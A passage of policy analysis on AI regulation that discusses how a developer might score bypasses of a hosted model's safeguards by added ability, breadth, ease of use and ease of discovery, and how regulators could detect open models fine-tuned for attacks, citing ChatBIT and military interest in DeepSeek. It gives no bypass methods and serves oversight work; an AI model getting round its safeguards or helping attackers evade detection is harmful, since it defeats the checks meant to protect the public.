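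If a developer still hosts a model, the evidence should show how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has proposed scoring bypasses by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. The first measure would have been the most useful in June, when the central dispute was whether other models could already do the same thing. A government that wants to restrict access by nationality would also need to have a system for checking nationality before it issues the order.

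Once a model is published, enforcing the EU's compute threshold depends on records kept by the company that modifies it. An honest company can supply those records, but someone preparing a model for an attack won't, and the fine-tuning may take only a few hours on rented chips, too little to stand out among a data center's ordinary jobs. A regulator would have to look for signs of use instead, such as payments, customer records, seized computers or traces left in an attack. Outsiders know about ChatBIT and the PLA's interest in DeepSeek largely because Chinese researchers and military buyers published papers, patents and procurement notices, which they could stop doing.
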